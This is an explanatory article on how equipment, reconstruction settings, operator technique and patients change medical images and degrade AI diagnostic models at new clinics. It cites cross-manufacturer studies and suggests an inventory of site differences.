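# Image quality and medical AI at new sites: equipment, operators, lighting and patient cooperation

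## How a medical image is made and what a model needs from it

An AI image reader is a program that takes a medical image, such as an X-ray, a CT scan or a photograph of the retina, and returns a score for how likely a disease is. Developers train these programs on images that doctors have labelled, then offer them to clinics whose machines, staff and patients were not included in the development.

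A clinic that is offered an AI program has to find out whether it will read the clinic's images as well as it read the developer's. A 2022 review, cited in Soliman's *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), found that 70 of 86 deep learning algorithms did worse on outside data, and about a quarter did much worse. Since May 2026 the American College of Radiology (ACR) has had formal guidance on choosing such tools and testing them locally before use. A local test shows whether a model fails, but the clinic also needs to know why, because more training images will fix some failures but not others.

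Most of the relevant details concern how the image was made. They include which machines made the training images, what software processed them, which type of file the model expects, how much it shrinks the picture, and who chose the cut-off for a positive result. Any of these can differ between two sites even when the patients are much the same.

### From the X-ray tube to the score

In mammography, a tube sends X-rays through the compressed breast and a detector on the far side records those that get through. Fat lets more through than dense tissue or calcium does. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists the beam's spectrum, dose and angle among the things that alter an X-ray image. Some detector elements respond more strongly than their neighbours and a few are dead, so the machine corrects for both before it saves the image.

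Unlike a mammogram, which is a picture as soon as it is taken, a CT or MRI scan starts as raw measurements, and software has to compute the picture from them. *Efficient Computing for Medical Image Acquisition and Reconstruction* (2026) treats this computation as a separate stage. In CT, it includes choosing a kernel, a filter that makes the picture smoother or sharper.

The kernel can change the size a model measures. Soliman (2026), in *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, ran one nodule detector on scans that a lung screening trial had reconstructed twice from the same raw data, once with a soft kernel and once with a sharp one. The measured diameter changed by 0.27 mm on average, and 8 of the 155 nodules crossed the 6 or 8 mm cut-offs that help doctors decide on follow-up. The detector's confidence that it had found a nodule barely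 changed. Simulated noise on a separate set of scans lowered that confidence, most of all for nodules under 6 mm, but left the measurements stable. Soliman tested only one detector, so the sizes of these effects may differ for others.

The manufacturer's software then adjusts the mammogram for human viewing, for instance by changing the brightness curve and sharpening edges. The standard format for medical image files, DICOM (2022), has two labels for digital X-rays. "FOR PROCESSING" marks an image with detector corrections only, and "FOR PRESENTATION" marks one that is ready to view. The standard does not specify what processing either has had. Its stated reason is that detectors and algorithms are too diverse to standardise. DICOM (2026) keeps both labels. A clinic can therefore send a model a file with the right label but the wrong processing, and the file's header may not show the difference.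 Soliman found that the header's kernel field read "STANDARD" for CT images made with two quite different reconstruction methods, though four simple pixel measurements could tell the methods apart almost perfectly.

Then another program prepares the file for the model. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) describes stretching each image's range from darkest to brightest value across 256 grey levels, smoothing the image slightly, and shrinking it until the short side is 518 pixels. With this stretching, one very bright object in the frame sets the top of the scale and leaves fewer grey levels for the tissue around it.

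Shrinking an image can also make small masses harder to detect. A mammogram can be 3580 by 2812 pixels. In *Impact of Input Resolution on Mammographic Mass Detection*, Buyukdemirci and Saritas (2026) trained 18 detectors at six image sizes, from 512 by 416 to 1600 by 1280. At the smallest size, each pixel covers about seven by seven original pixels. They scored detection from 0 to 1, counting a mass as found when the predicted box overlapped the true one by enough. From the smallest size to the largest, the median score for the smallest third of masses rose from 0.367 to 0.441, while the scores for medium and large masses rose by 0.007 and 0.032. In one mammogram with two small neighbouring masses, one of nine detectors found both at the lowest resolution, and seven of nine did at the highest.

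Higher resolution helps only up to a point. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) used 816,183 chest X-rays and found that increasing resolution from 224 to 512 pixels a side helped mainly with small, localised findings. Increasing it further to 1024 brought a significant gain in only 2 of 15 comparisons. Developers therefore need to know how small the smallest finding is and how many pixels it covers in the image the model receives.

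The model turns those pixels into a number, usually between 0 and 1.

### Contrast, noise, sharpness and artefacts

Radiologists describe problems with image quality in terms of contrast, noise and sharpness. Contrast is the difference in brightness between a structure and its surroundings. It is low when a tumour lies in dense breast tissue, because both appear white. Noise is random fluctuation in brightness. *Optimisation in general radiography* explains that much of it comes from the limited number of X-ray photons that form the image. A CT scan at a very low dose therefore makes an even grey liver look grainy. Sharpness is how well the image preserves edges and small details. Breathing in during a chest X-ray, for example, blurs the diaphragm.

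An artefact is a feature of an image that comes from the device, the operator or movement rather than from the patient's anatomy. Some are harmless, at least to a human reader, such as the letter L that a radiographer places beside the chest to mark the left side.

### What a network picks up from labelled images

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the developer feeds in an image, compares the resulting score with the doctor's label, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the score less wrong. Repeating this over many thousands of images produces a network whose scores match the labels. Nobody specifies which part of the image the network should use, so its scores can depend on anything that separates the labelled groups, including fine patterns in the grain of the image that a person would never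 notice.

Researchers disagree about how much networks depend on such texture. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, combined the outline of one everyday object with the surface of another, and found that networks tended to classify the images by surface, while people used the outline. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected that this test forced a choice between the two cues and also spread the texture over the background. When they removed one cue at a time instead, a standard network kept 80% of its accuracy after they smoothed the texture away, but only 28% after they cut the pictures into small tiles and shuffled them, which breaks up local shapes.

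The pattern was different for medical images. Removing colour substantially harmed performance on most of the datasets that had colour. Smoothing the texture did moderate harm on tissue slides and blood cells, and little on photographs of retina and skin. For blood vessels, *Investigating the Visual Cues of CNNs for Vascular Segmentation* (dos Santos Silva and Comin, 2026) found that brightness mattered more than texture and that networks typically used an area only about 20 pixels across. So networks rely on whatever fine, local cues suit the images they trained on, not on texture alone, and the way an image is acquired can disturb nearly all of those cues.

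Medical images carry traces of the machines that made them. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) found that a simple classifier could identify an X-ray machine's manufacturer from among 15 with 86% accuracy, using the internal features of foundation models, which are large models pretrained on many images and then adapted to particular tasks. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that a network could learn to recognise which of four public collections a chest X-ray came from, and listed text markers, grey-level scaling and processing as likely clues.

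None of this proves that a network uses such clues to make a diagnosis. But suppose an intensive care ward uses portable machines from one manufacturer. The manufacturer is then correlated with disease in the training data, and the network can use it as a shortcut, a feature that goes with the label but isn't a sign of illness. The shortcut doesn't help at a clinic that uses other machines.

### From a score to a decision

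Someone still has to choose a threshold, the score above which the model flags a case as positive. The ten invented cases below use a threshold of 0.50.

| Case | Patient | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diseased | 0.92 | Yes |
| 2 | Diseased | 0.81 | Yes |
| 3 | Diseased | 0.74 | Yes |
| 4 | Healthy | 0.66 | Yes |
| 5 | Diseased | 0.58 | Yes |
| 6 | Healthy | 0.44 | No |
| 7 | Diseased | 0.37 | No |
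| 8 | Healthy | 0.29 | No |
| 9 | Healthy | 0.18 | No |
| 10 | Healthy | 0.07 | No |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased people the test flags, here four of five, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy people it clears, also four of five. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would catch case 7 and raise sensitivity to 100%, but it would also falsely flag case 6 and lower specificity to 60%.

AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table holds 25 such pairs, and the diseased case scores higher in 22 of them, which gives an AUC of 0.88. Suppose a new site's images are darker and every score falls by a quarter. The order of the cases and the AUC stay the same, but at the same threshold the model now flags only cases 1, 2 and 3 and misses two of the five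 diseased people. A good advertised AUC therefore does not guarantee that the threshold will work at a new site.

Guo and colleagues trained networks on images from one manufacturer's machines and tested them on images from another's. AUC fell by an average of 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for CT. Results varied widely between models. One prostate MRI model fell from 0.791 to 0.505, which is about chance, while a breast MRI model lost nothing. The small drop for CT, the most standardised of the three, is somewhat reassuring, but Soliman's later kernel result shows that a CT model can still find nodules and put them in the wrong size category.

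### Appearance change and information loss

Two photographs of the same mole can be bad in different ways. In the first, a warm lamp has given the whole picture a yellow cast, but the mole's outline and uneven pigment are still visible, and a dermatologist can easily allow for the lamp. A model trained on photographs taken in neutral light may well get it wrong, because medical models can depend heavily on colour. In the second, the camera moved, which blurred the mole's border into the surrounding skin and merged the small dots of pigment.

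The yellow photograph is an example of *appearance change*, in which the way an image is made alters how it looks but leaves the evidence of disease intact. The blurred photograph is an example of *information loss*. No reader can recover the missing evidence from that image, however many other photographs the developer adds to the training set. The clinic has to retake the picture or, if it can't, treat the image as ungradable, meaning too poor to read.

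Depending on the disease, the same fault can remove the evidence a model needs or leave it in the image but mislead the model. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020) blurred mammograms to nine levels, from none to severe, and gave 720 exams to ten radiologists and a set of neural networks. For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, blurring made the networks less accurate but barely affected the radiologists. Networks trained on blurred images separated cancers from non-cancers about as well as the original networks had on unblurred ones. The evidence was therefore still in the blurred images, but the original networks had been using the wrong part of it, perhaps the borders of lesions rather than the bright interior that radiologists use.

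The results were different for microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can signal cancer. Blurring worsened the performance of both radiologists and networks, and training on blurred images recovered only a little of the loss, least of all with the most severe blur. Blur destroys the evidence needed to detect specks that small. The reading set held only 30 malignant soft tissue lesions, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the logic of the experiment is sound. If retraining on altered images restores a model's performance on them, the alteration changed the images' appearance without destroying the evidence the model needs.

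A quicker check is whether radiologists can still read the images the model fails on. If they can, the images still contain the information needed for the diagnosis. If they can't, that is weaker evidence that the information is lost, because in the same study the retrained networks coped better with blurred calcifications than the radiologists did.

Recent work finds large but repairable losses in model performance. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction*, trained a model to grade breast density on one make of scanner and tested it on another. On the same mammograms, its AUC was 0.52 with the full range of grey values in the file, 0.80 with only the range meant for display, and 0.89 after they fitted a single brightness curve to each image.

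Stenhede and Ranjbar (2026), in *Does Vendor Image Processing Matter?*, tested the effect of image processing on heart ultrasound, using a filter that imitates one manufacturer's on-screen look. A network trained on unfiltered images outlined the heart muscle with an overlap score of 76.0 out of 100 on unfiltered images and 64.5 on filtered ones. With filtered images in training as well, the score was 75.7. On a second dataset, the mismatch lowered the score by less than one point, so the effect of unfamiliar processing varies a good deal.

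Lost information can be hard to spot because software can now make a poor image look good. In *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026), all staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, put an artificial lesion into a brain MRI and reconstructed the image as though the scanner had run four and eight times faster than normal. At eight times the normal speed, the lesion vanished with both conventional software and a neural network. The conventional image was visibly bad, which would have warned a radiologist, but the neural network's image looked fit for diagnosis.

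In one CT study, three readers rated low-dose images with AI reconstruction higher for quality than standard images (3.6 against 3.4 out of 5), but found 136 of 161 liver metastases on them, compared with 159 on the standard images. The dose and the software both changed, so it is unclear which caused the readers to find 23 fewer.

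## Finding the equipment differences between sites

The problem in that liver study is harder for a clinic adopting an AI program, because the clinic's machines may differ from the developer's in many ways at once. The clinic should list those differences before it runs the model.

### An inventory to fill in

The inventory needs one column for the development site, which the developer has to supply, and one for the new site. Without the developer's column, the clinic can't tell which of its images differ from those used to develop the model. Here is an invented example for a program that finds lung nodules on CT.

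| Item | Development site | New site |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer and model | Maker A, one model | Makers A and B, three models |
| Year installed | 2019 | 2011, 2018, 2024 |
| Software version | 5.1 | 4.0, 5.1, not recorded |
| Dose | Low | Low on two scanners, standard on the oldest |
| Slice thickness | 1 mm | 1 mm and 2 mm |
| Reconstruction kernel | Medium-soft | Medium-soft and sharp, both saved |
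| Later processing | None | AI noise reduction on the newest scanner |
| Share of patients with nodules | 35% | 20%, 22%, 48% |

The kernel row needs attention first, because someone has to decide which of the two saved versions goes to the model. The sheet records the machine's age because detectors and X-ray tubes wear, and an old machine may be unable to run the developer's protocol. The last row covers patients, since two scanners in one hospital often serve different people. The sheet also needs a date, because a software upgrade can change several entries at once.

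Most of the equipment details are in the DICOM header, the block of text fields that travels with each image. In *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (2026), Avci, Borges and colleagues explain that an MRI header holds the timings, the type of scan, the scanner's maker and the reconstruction settings. They warn that in large archives these fields are often missing, inconsistent or typed in by hand. They left the free-text description of each scan out of their groupings because hospitals fill it in so differently.

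*EchoDino* (2026), which presents a foundation model for children's heart ultrasound, includes the kind of manufacturer table a clinic should ask for. In one of its collections, 16,386 studies are labeled GE and 1,622 Philips, so a clinic with Philips machines can see that its equipment is in the minority. The manufacturer names need some cleaning, though, because the table lists GE under three names and TomTec under two spellings. TomTec is known for analysis software, so that label may record the program that last saved the file and not the ultrasound machine.

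Asking the staff is no more reliable on its own. In *CT acquisition protocols in lung cancer screening*, a worldwide survey, some hospitals misunderstood a question about their own scanners' detector settings. It is better to collect the headers from a few weeks of routine images and then ask the staff to explain anything that looks odd.

Software may help find wrong headers. Avci and colleagues trained a model to match brain scans with their headers, then deliberately introduced errors into some headers. Poor matches identified the large errors almost perfectly (AUC 0.976 to 0.997), but subtler wrong or missing entries were harder to detect. Because the errors were artificial, it is still unclear how well the check works on a hospital's real mistakes.

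### MRI: timings and field strength

An MRI scanner's magnet lines up some of the hydrogen nuclei in the body's water and fat. A radio pulse tips them over, and they give off a signal as they recover. The *flip angle* is how far the pulse tips them, the *repetition time* is the wait before the next pulse, and the *echo time* is the wait before the scanner records the signal. Tissues recover at different speeds, so the operator can choose what looks bright by changing the waits. Short waits make the brain's white matter brighter than its grey matter, while long waits make fluid bright.

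Field strength, measured in tesla (T), is a property of the magnet. A 3 T scanner gets more signal than a 1.5 T scanner, but tissues also recover at different speeds after each radio pulse in the stronger field, so the same timing settings produce a different contrast. MRI also lacks a fixed brightness scale. In CT, 0 means water and −1,000 means air on every scanner, but an MRI value of 300 can't be interpreted without knowing the scan settings.

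In *Volumetry of Selected Brain Regions*, Seehafer, Schmill and colleagues (2025) show how much scanner differences can affect a finished product. They scanned each of ten healthy adults (average age 27) on four scanners on one hospital campus within four hours, then measured their brains with a certified AI program. The average whole-brain volume was 1,215 ml on a Philips 1.5 T scanner and 1,313 ml on a Siemens 1.5 T scanner, a difference of 8%.

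The program also ranks each brain against healthy people of the same age and sex. The ten people averaged the 18th percentile on the first scanner and the 65th on the second. Someone with a baseline scan on the Siemens machine and a follow-up on the Philips one could appear to have lost a good deal of brain tissue.

Its developer, mediaire, had trained this program on about 3,000 scans from Philips, Siemens and GE machines of different field strengths, and had artificially varied their contrast and resolution. This variety did not make the measurements interchangeable. It may still have helped, but Seehafer and colleagues had no version trained on less varied data for comparison. The study also had only ten young volunteers, and the hospital had not matched the scan settings because the aim was to test its everyday protocols.

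Measurements of the brain's fluid-filled spaces were nearly the same on every scanner, because fluid contrasts strongly with tissue whatever the settings. Measurements of the outer brain, where the program has to find the faint border between grey and white matter, varied more between scanners. Changing the receiver coil around the head made almost no difference, so the coil can go near the bottom of the inventory.

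A single correction factor per scanner would not fix such differences. *The efficacy of multisite MRI scanners for total brain volume measurements* compares a GE and a Siemens scanner of different field strengths. On the stronger 3 T scanner, the putamen and the amygdala, two small structures deep in the brain, measured 13% and 10% larger, while the thalamus measured 6.6% smaller. The stronger magnet sharpens some borders and blurs others. Whole-brain measurements were similar on both scanners, and *Estimation of reference curves for brain atrophy and analysis of robustness* also cites studies in which field strength barely changed them, so the size of the problem depends on the structure a program measures. The same paper lists software version and unevenness in the scanner's position-encoding magnets as other factors that alter measurements.

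Settings from different manufacturers need to be converted to the same definitions before they are compared. In the Seehafer study, the repetition time was 7.1 milliseconds on the Philips 1.5 T scanner and 1,890 milliseconds on the Siemens one, mostly because the two manufacturers define the term differently. For this type of scan, Philips counts the time between successive small pulses, while Siemens counts the time between the larger preparation pulses that start each series of small pulses.

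### CT: dose, slice thickness and kernel

*A comparative analysis of image harmonization techniques* describes a way to study the effect of a lower CT dose without scanning anyone twice. The method adds noise to the raw data of 100 lung scans to simulate 25% and 10% of the original dose, then reconstructs the images at each of the three doses with three kernels. The same nodule differs in texture and appearance across the nine versions.

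The scanner averages everything within a slice, so if a slice contains the edge of a nodule and some air, the recorded value falls in between and the edge blurs. *Development of a lung nodule volumetry tool for quality assurance assessment* found that nodule volumes became less accurate as slices grew thicker. It also found that combining a sharp kernel with a smaller field of view led to large overestimates of the volume of faint, partly solid nodules. A sharp kernel brings out edges but amplifies noise, and a smaller field of view increases the noise in each pixel. The field of view should therefore have its own row.

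The reconstruction kernel can matter more than either. Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules*, ran a commercial program on the screening scans of 300 people in Tianjin, China. One Siemens scanner made all the scans, and the researchers varied only the reconstruction. In lung screening, the most worrying nodule decides the follow-up, and the researchers defined it as the nodule with the largest solid part. Two radiologists agreed that 111 of the 300 people had such a nodule. The program flagged 77.5% of those 111 on images made with a medium-soft kernel, and 31.5% on images made with a sharp one.

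The program could still find the nodules. It marked 87.4% of them with the first kernel and 82.0% with the second, a gap that chance could explain. It went wrong when sorting them by type. Its answer matched the radiologists' for 50 of 57 nodules with the medium-soft kernel but only 11 of 62 with the sharp one. In one example it labelled a solid nodule as calcified, and calcified nodules don't count towards follow-up. Going from 1 mm to 2 mm slices had little effect, with a sensitivity of 74.8%.

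A clinic can avoid this loss without retraining the program. The radiologists in Tianjin used the medium-soft images to find nodules and the sharp ones to measure them, so the hospital had both. A clinic that does the same only has to send the program the right series, but that series can be hard to identify by name because Siemens numbers its kernels and GE uses words. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) groups GE's "standard" and "bone" with Siemens kernels below B40, and GE's "lung" with those of B50 and above, which is a reasonable starting point for matching the two.

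Hospitals also choose different imaging settings. In the worldwide survey, 43 of 67 responses included 1 mm slices, but slice thickness ranged from 0.625 to 1.5 mm, and kernels varied greatly.

Using the same protocol at every site does not remove all the differences between scanners. *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (2025) reports scans of a phantom, a manufactured stand-in for a patient's body, on Siemens, Philips and GE machines with the same protocol and dose. The images still fell into groups by manufacturer and by scanner model. Differences between patients can't explain this, because every machine scanned the same object. Two scanners with identical settings in the inventory may therefore still produce different images, so the model name needs its own entry.

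### X-ray: beam, detector and hidden processing

The operator or an automatic control sets the tube voltage, which controls the energy of the X-ray beam. A higher-energy beam passes through bone more easily, so bone stands out less from soft tissue. The amount of radiation determines the noise, as in CT, and the detector's material and pixel size determine how much fine detail it records. The inventory can include all of these settings and detector properties.

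The manufacturer's processing is difficult to document. Guo and colleagues point out that outsiders don't know how it affects the image because it is proprietary. A clinic can still record the name and version of the processing and ask whether the machine can also export the unprocessed file. This is worthwhile because differences in processing can often be corrected, as in the breast density study by Lu and colleagues.

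### Retinal photography: field angle and pupil size

A retinal camera photographs the back of the eye through the pupil. Its *field angle* is the width of the view. Most screening cameras cover 45 degrees, and some have narrower settings of 30 or 20. Everything looks larger in a 30-degree photograph than in the 45-degree photographs a model may have been trained on, which is an appearance change. The narrower photograph also leaves out part of the retina, and training cannot help a model find bleeding outside the frame.

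Light has to enter and leave the eye through the pupil, so each camera also has a minimum pupil size, below which part of the photograph goes dark. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* (Srinivasan, Surya and colleagues, 2022) lists minimum sizes from 3.5 to 4 mm for six cameras that work without pupil-widening drops. Pupils shrink with age, so a difference of half a millimetre can determine whether an older patient's photograph is usable.

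The same study compared cameras in Thailand's national screening programme for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. It covered 19,408 photographs of 4,852 people. Retina specialists judged which photographs were readable and whether they showed disease, and the researchers compared a deep learning program with the specialists. The ungradable shares below are calculated from the study's counts. One camera model appears twice, at two resolutions.

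| Camera | Megapixels | Photographs | Ungradable | Ungradable photographs the program recognised | Program's sensitivity on gradable photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kowa Nonmyd | 2 | 2,422 | 43% | 71.5% | 93.5% |
| Kowa Nonmyd α-DIII | 8 | 4,016 | 19% | 81.6% | 96.6% |
| Kowa Nonmyd 7 | 10 | 2,239 | 15% | 91.5% | 97.9% |
| Kowa Nonmyd WX | 12 | 778 | 6% | 84.4% | 89.7% |
| Kowa VX 10 α | 12.3 | 846 | 14% | 54.3% | 98.7% |
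| Kowa VX 20 | 15 | 3,542 | 12% | 95.1% | 91.9% |
| Kowa Nonmyd 7 | 16 | 1,742 | 28% | 96.4% | 94.6% |
| Nidek AFC 210 | 18 | 3,823 | 22% | 39.6% | 98.4% |

On photographs that the specialists could read, the program's sensitivity stayed between about 90% and 99% with every camera, while that of the regional staff who normally read the images ranged from 43.6% to 85.6%. These results are fairly reassuring about differences between cameras, but they cover only one program.

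However, the share of ungradable photographs ranged from 6% to 43% across cameras. The program recognised nearly all the unreadable photographs from some cameras but only four in ten from the Nidek, which had the highest resolution. A clinic that relied on the program to reject bad photographs would have had very different results depending on its camera.

The study can't show that the cameras caused these gaps. The same Kowa model had 15% ungradable photographs at 10 megapixels and 28% at 16, and the extra pixels are unlikely to explain the increase. The clinics differed in their patients as well as their cameras, and presumably in their staff and rooms too. People with ungradable photographs were older, 66 on average against 58, and older people have smaller pupils and more cataracts.

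### Pathology: the stain and the slide scanner

In digital pathology, a laboratory cuts tissue into thin sections and stains them, usually with one dye that turns cell nuclei blue-purple and another that turns the rest pink. A slide scanner then photographs the section under magnification. The colour of the image depends on the section's thickness, the dye batch and the staining time, as well as the scanner's lamp, lens, sensor and colour processing. An inventory therefore needs to include the staining protocol as well as the scanner's model, magnification and pixel size.

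A laboratory can isolate the scanner's effect on an image by putting the same glass slide through several machines. *SCORPION* (2025), from the company Lunit, provides 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five scanners. Similar tests would be useful for every type of imaging, but researchers cannot give a patient five CT scans just to compare machines.

Larger models still have this problem. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) tested foundation models on a multi-scanner collection and found that their outputs depended on the scanner. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a benchmark of 20 such models across 34 medical centres, which found the same weakness in all of them to some extent. It also cites a study of identical slides on different scanners, in which neither a model's size nor the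 amount of its training data reliably predicted how well it handled scanner differences.

In that study, the AUC stayed largely stable between scanners while the predicted probabilities shifted. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) notes that the sensitivity then changes if the threshold stays the same. The darker images in the invented table of ten patients had the same effect. If the model still ranks the cases in the same order at the new site, the clinic may need a new threshold but no new training images.

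### Models tested on another manufacturer's machines

The broadest comparison across types of imaging is still the 2024 cross-manufacturer test by Guo and colleagues. For each of seven public datasets, they trained networks on one manufacturer's images for a diagnostic task, such as finding a kidney tumour, then tested them on held-out patients from both that manufacturer and a second one. They repeated each experiment ten times with different random splits. The AUC was lower on the second manufacturer's images in ten of the thirteen comparisons in their table.

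| Type of imaging | Datasets | Comparisons | Mean change in AUC | Largest fall | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | 2 | 4 | −0.097 | −0.286 | +0.005 |
| X-ray | 1 | 2 | −0.067 | −0.116 | −0.018 |
| CT | 4 | 7 | −0.02 | −0.056 | +0.013 |

There is little evidence for this often-cited ranking, with MRI worst and CT best. The MRI average depends on one result, from a prostate network that was trained on Siemens scans and fell to about chance. Without it, the average MRI loss would be 0.034, close to that of CT. In the opposite direction, the prostate network trained on the other makes fell only from 0.692 to 0.657, though it was also weaker to begin with.

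The X-ray figure comes from one Brazilian hospital and two manufacturers that the dataset doesn't name. One network's score fell by 0.018 and the other's by 0.116. The results also varied a lot between runs. The score of the breast MRI network trained on GE scans fell from 0.836 (standard deviation 0.085) to 0.764 (standard deviation 0.138).

Differences between patients could also have affected the results, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. The two test sets always contained different people, and the prostate scans came from three Dutch centres, which may have owned different makes of scanner. The study's main finding, that a change of manufacturer usually lowers performance, has held up. The size of the drop for each type of imaging is much less certain, and later work has weakened the idea that CT is safe from it.

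Karimijafarbigloo, Khosravi and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonized Feature Conditioning and Frequency-Prompt Personalization for Multi-Rater Medical Segmentation*, trained two programs to outline lung nodules on CT scans from GE, Toshiba and Philips machines, then tested them only on Siemens scans. Overlap with the radiologists' outlines, scored out of 100, was 83.02 for one program and 85.30 for the other, compared with 89.17 and 90.78 when both training and testing used scans from all manufacturers.

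These falls of five or six points are also rough estimates, because the higher scores came from different patients and the programs had fewer scans to train on for the Siemens test. The scans came from a public collection that Guo and colleagues had also used. In their study, a network that sorted nodules into benign-looking and malignant-looking lost only 0.032 to 0.048 in AUC. The two scales aren't comparable, but the Siemens test fits Guo and colleagues' suspicion that outlining would suffer more than sorting. A clinic should look for evidence on its own task as well as its own type of scanner.

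Some results are reassuring. In the lung tumour study that grouped the kernels, models fine-tuned on Siemens scans made with contrast dye outlined tumours about equally well on GE and other scanners and across the three groups of kernels, though two of the models did noticeably worse on some scans without dye. In *TriALS* (2026), a competition to outline liver lesions, scans from Egypt were noisier and had larger pixels than those from China or a third site, but the teams' scores did not differ significantly between sites. The comparison included only six or seven teams, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

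### Separating the scanner from its patients

The inventory's last row records the share of patients with disease because, when that share differs between scanners, a model can learn to predict disease from which scanner took the image. Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, studied 460 liver MRI examinations from three scanners. The share of patients with cirrhosis, the most severe scarring, was 38% on one scanner, 52% on another and 61% on the third.

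Any of their models could have relied on that shortcut. They tested many ways of turning the images into features, including a foundation model's, and a simple classifier could identify the scanner from every one, with an AUC between 0.857 and 0.998. But the features that identified the scanner most clearly were not the ones that did worst on an unfamiliar scanner, so a clinic can't predict that a model will fail just from finding a scanner's signature in its features.

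In heart ultrasound, a difference between patients or hospitals can look like a difference between manufacturers. *Domain Shift in Echocardiography* (2026) compared GE and Philips images from three public datasets. The GE images did not form one group, because all the images in one dataset, CAMUS, stood apart from the rest. Someone who had compared only CAMUS with a set of Philips images would have wrongly attributed the difference to the manufacturer.

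Grouping images by hospital isn't reliable either. Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking domain generalization in medical image segmentation*, argue that differences within one centre can be as large as those between centres, and they propose treating every image as its own source. Their evidence is a set of example pictures, which can't establish how common such large differences within a centre are. The Seehafer study is small but provides stronger evidence, because the same people went from the 18th to the 65th percentile when scanned on different machines on one campus.

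Avci and colleagues counted 21,660 different combinations of scanner and settings in 169,634 brain scans made at two London hospital trusts between 2020 and 2022. Many of these combinations differ in timing by only a few milliseconds, which does not visibly change the image. Merging such near-duplicates left 1,415 groups. A clinic cannot test a model on every combination, but it can sort its own list by number of patients and start with the few that produce most of the images the model will receive.

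## Controlling operator technique

An equipment inventory doesn't cover operator technique. Two staff members can examine the same patient on the same machine, with the same settings, and produce images different enough to change a model's result. More training images may solve the problem when the images differ only in appearance, but if an operator leaves part of the organ out of the picture, the clinic has to improve the technique.

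### Ultrasound

An ultrasound probe sends pulses of high-frequency sound into the body and builds a picture from the echoes. The operator moves it by hand, constantly making small adjustments to its position, direction, pressure and angle, as Huh and Park (2026) describe in *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*. They add that if the operator never gets the right view, neither an expert nor an algorithm can recover it afterwards.

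Probe position matters because bone and air block ultrasound. To image the heart, the operator has to place the probe over a gap between the ribs, either beside the breastbone (the parasternal views) or lower on the left side of the chest, near the tip of the heart (the apical views). If the probe sits partly on a rib, the rib casts a black shadow across the image.

The angle determines which slice of the organ appears. In the apical four-chamber view, the slice should run the whole length of the heart. If it misses the tip, the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, looks short and round instead of bullet-shaped. This fault, called foreshortening, is easy to overlook because the picture may still be sharp, but a program that measures the chamber's volume from it will underestimate the volume. Lenning, Garrison and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical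 Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice Users*, used the bullet shape as part of their test for the correct slice. Only 37% of the clips that second- and third-year emergency medicine residents made without software help passed that test.

If the operator presses too lightly, the probe loses contact with the skin and parts of the image go dark. Pressing too hard can flatten a vein or deform soft tissue, which changes any measurement of it.

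The operator also sets the gain, which is how strongly the machine amplifies the echoes. With low gain, faint structures disappear, and with high gain, grey speckle fills fluid that should look black. Developers can imitate moderate changes in gain by brightening and darkening their training images. The operator then chooses which frames to save. Calculating how much blood each beat pumps requires images of the heart at its fullest and its emptiest, so a frame frozen at the wrong moment gives a wrong result even if the image is clear.

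More training data can help with views that are slightly tilted or off-centre but still include the whole structure. Huh and Park warn that models trained only on experts' images may not work on novices' images.

### Chest X-rays and mammograms

For most chest X-rays, the patient stands with the chest against the detector and the beam passes from back to front. Patients too ill to stand have the X-ray in bed, with the detector behind them and the beam passing from front to back. The heart is then farther from the detector and casts a larger shadow, so a normal heart can look enlarged. A radiologist who knows the beam's direction can allow for this, and a model can learn to do so from enough images of both kinds. But because sicker patients get the front-to-back X-ray, a model may treat the beam's direction as a sign of disease.

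If the patient stands slightly turned, one lung looks darker than the other and the heart's outline shifts. Radiographers check for this by seeing whether the spine lies midway between the inner ends of the collarbones. A shallow breath leaves the diaphragm high and compresses the lower lungs, which then look white, much like pneumonia, and can hide a real patch of it. Radiographers count the ribs above the diaphragm, and nine or ten at the back usually means a full breath.

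Exposure faults are harder to notice on digital images than on film, where too little radiation produced a pale picture. A digital machine rescales the brightness, so an underexposed image can look normal at a glance but grainy in dense areas, such as behind the heart. Many machines store an exposure index with each image. This number reflects how much radiation reached the detector, and a clinic can check it without opening the image.

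In mammography, the radiographer usually takes two views of each breast, one from above and one at an angle, and has to draw the breast well forward onto the detector. Tissue near the chest wall or armpit that stays off the detector does not appear in the image, so a model can't flag a cancer there. On the angled view, radiographers look for the chest muscle reaching down to about the level of the nipple, which suggests that the image includes the deepest tissue.

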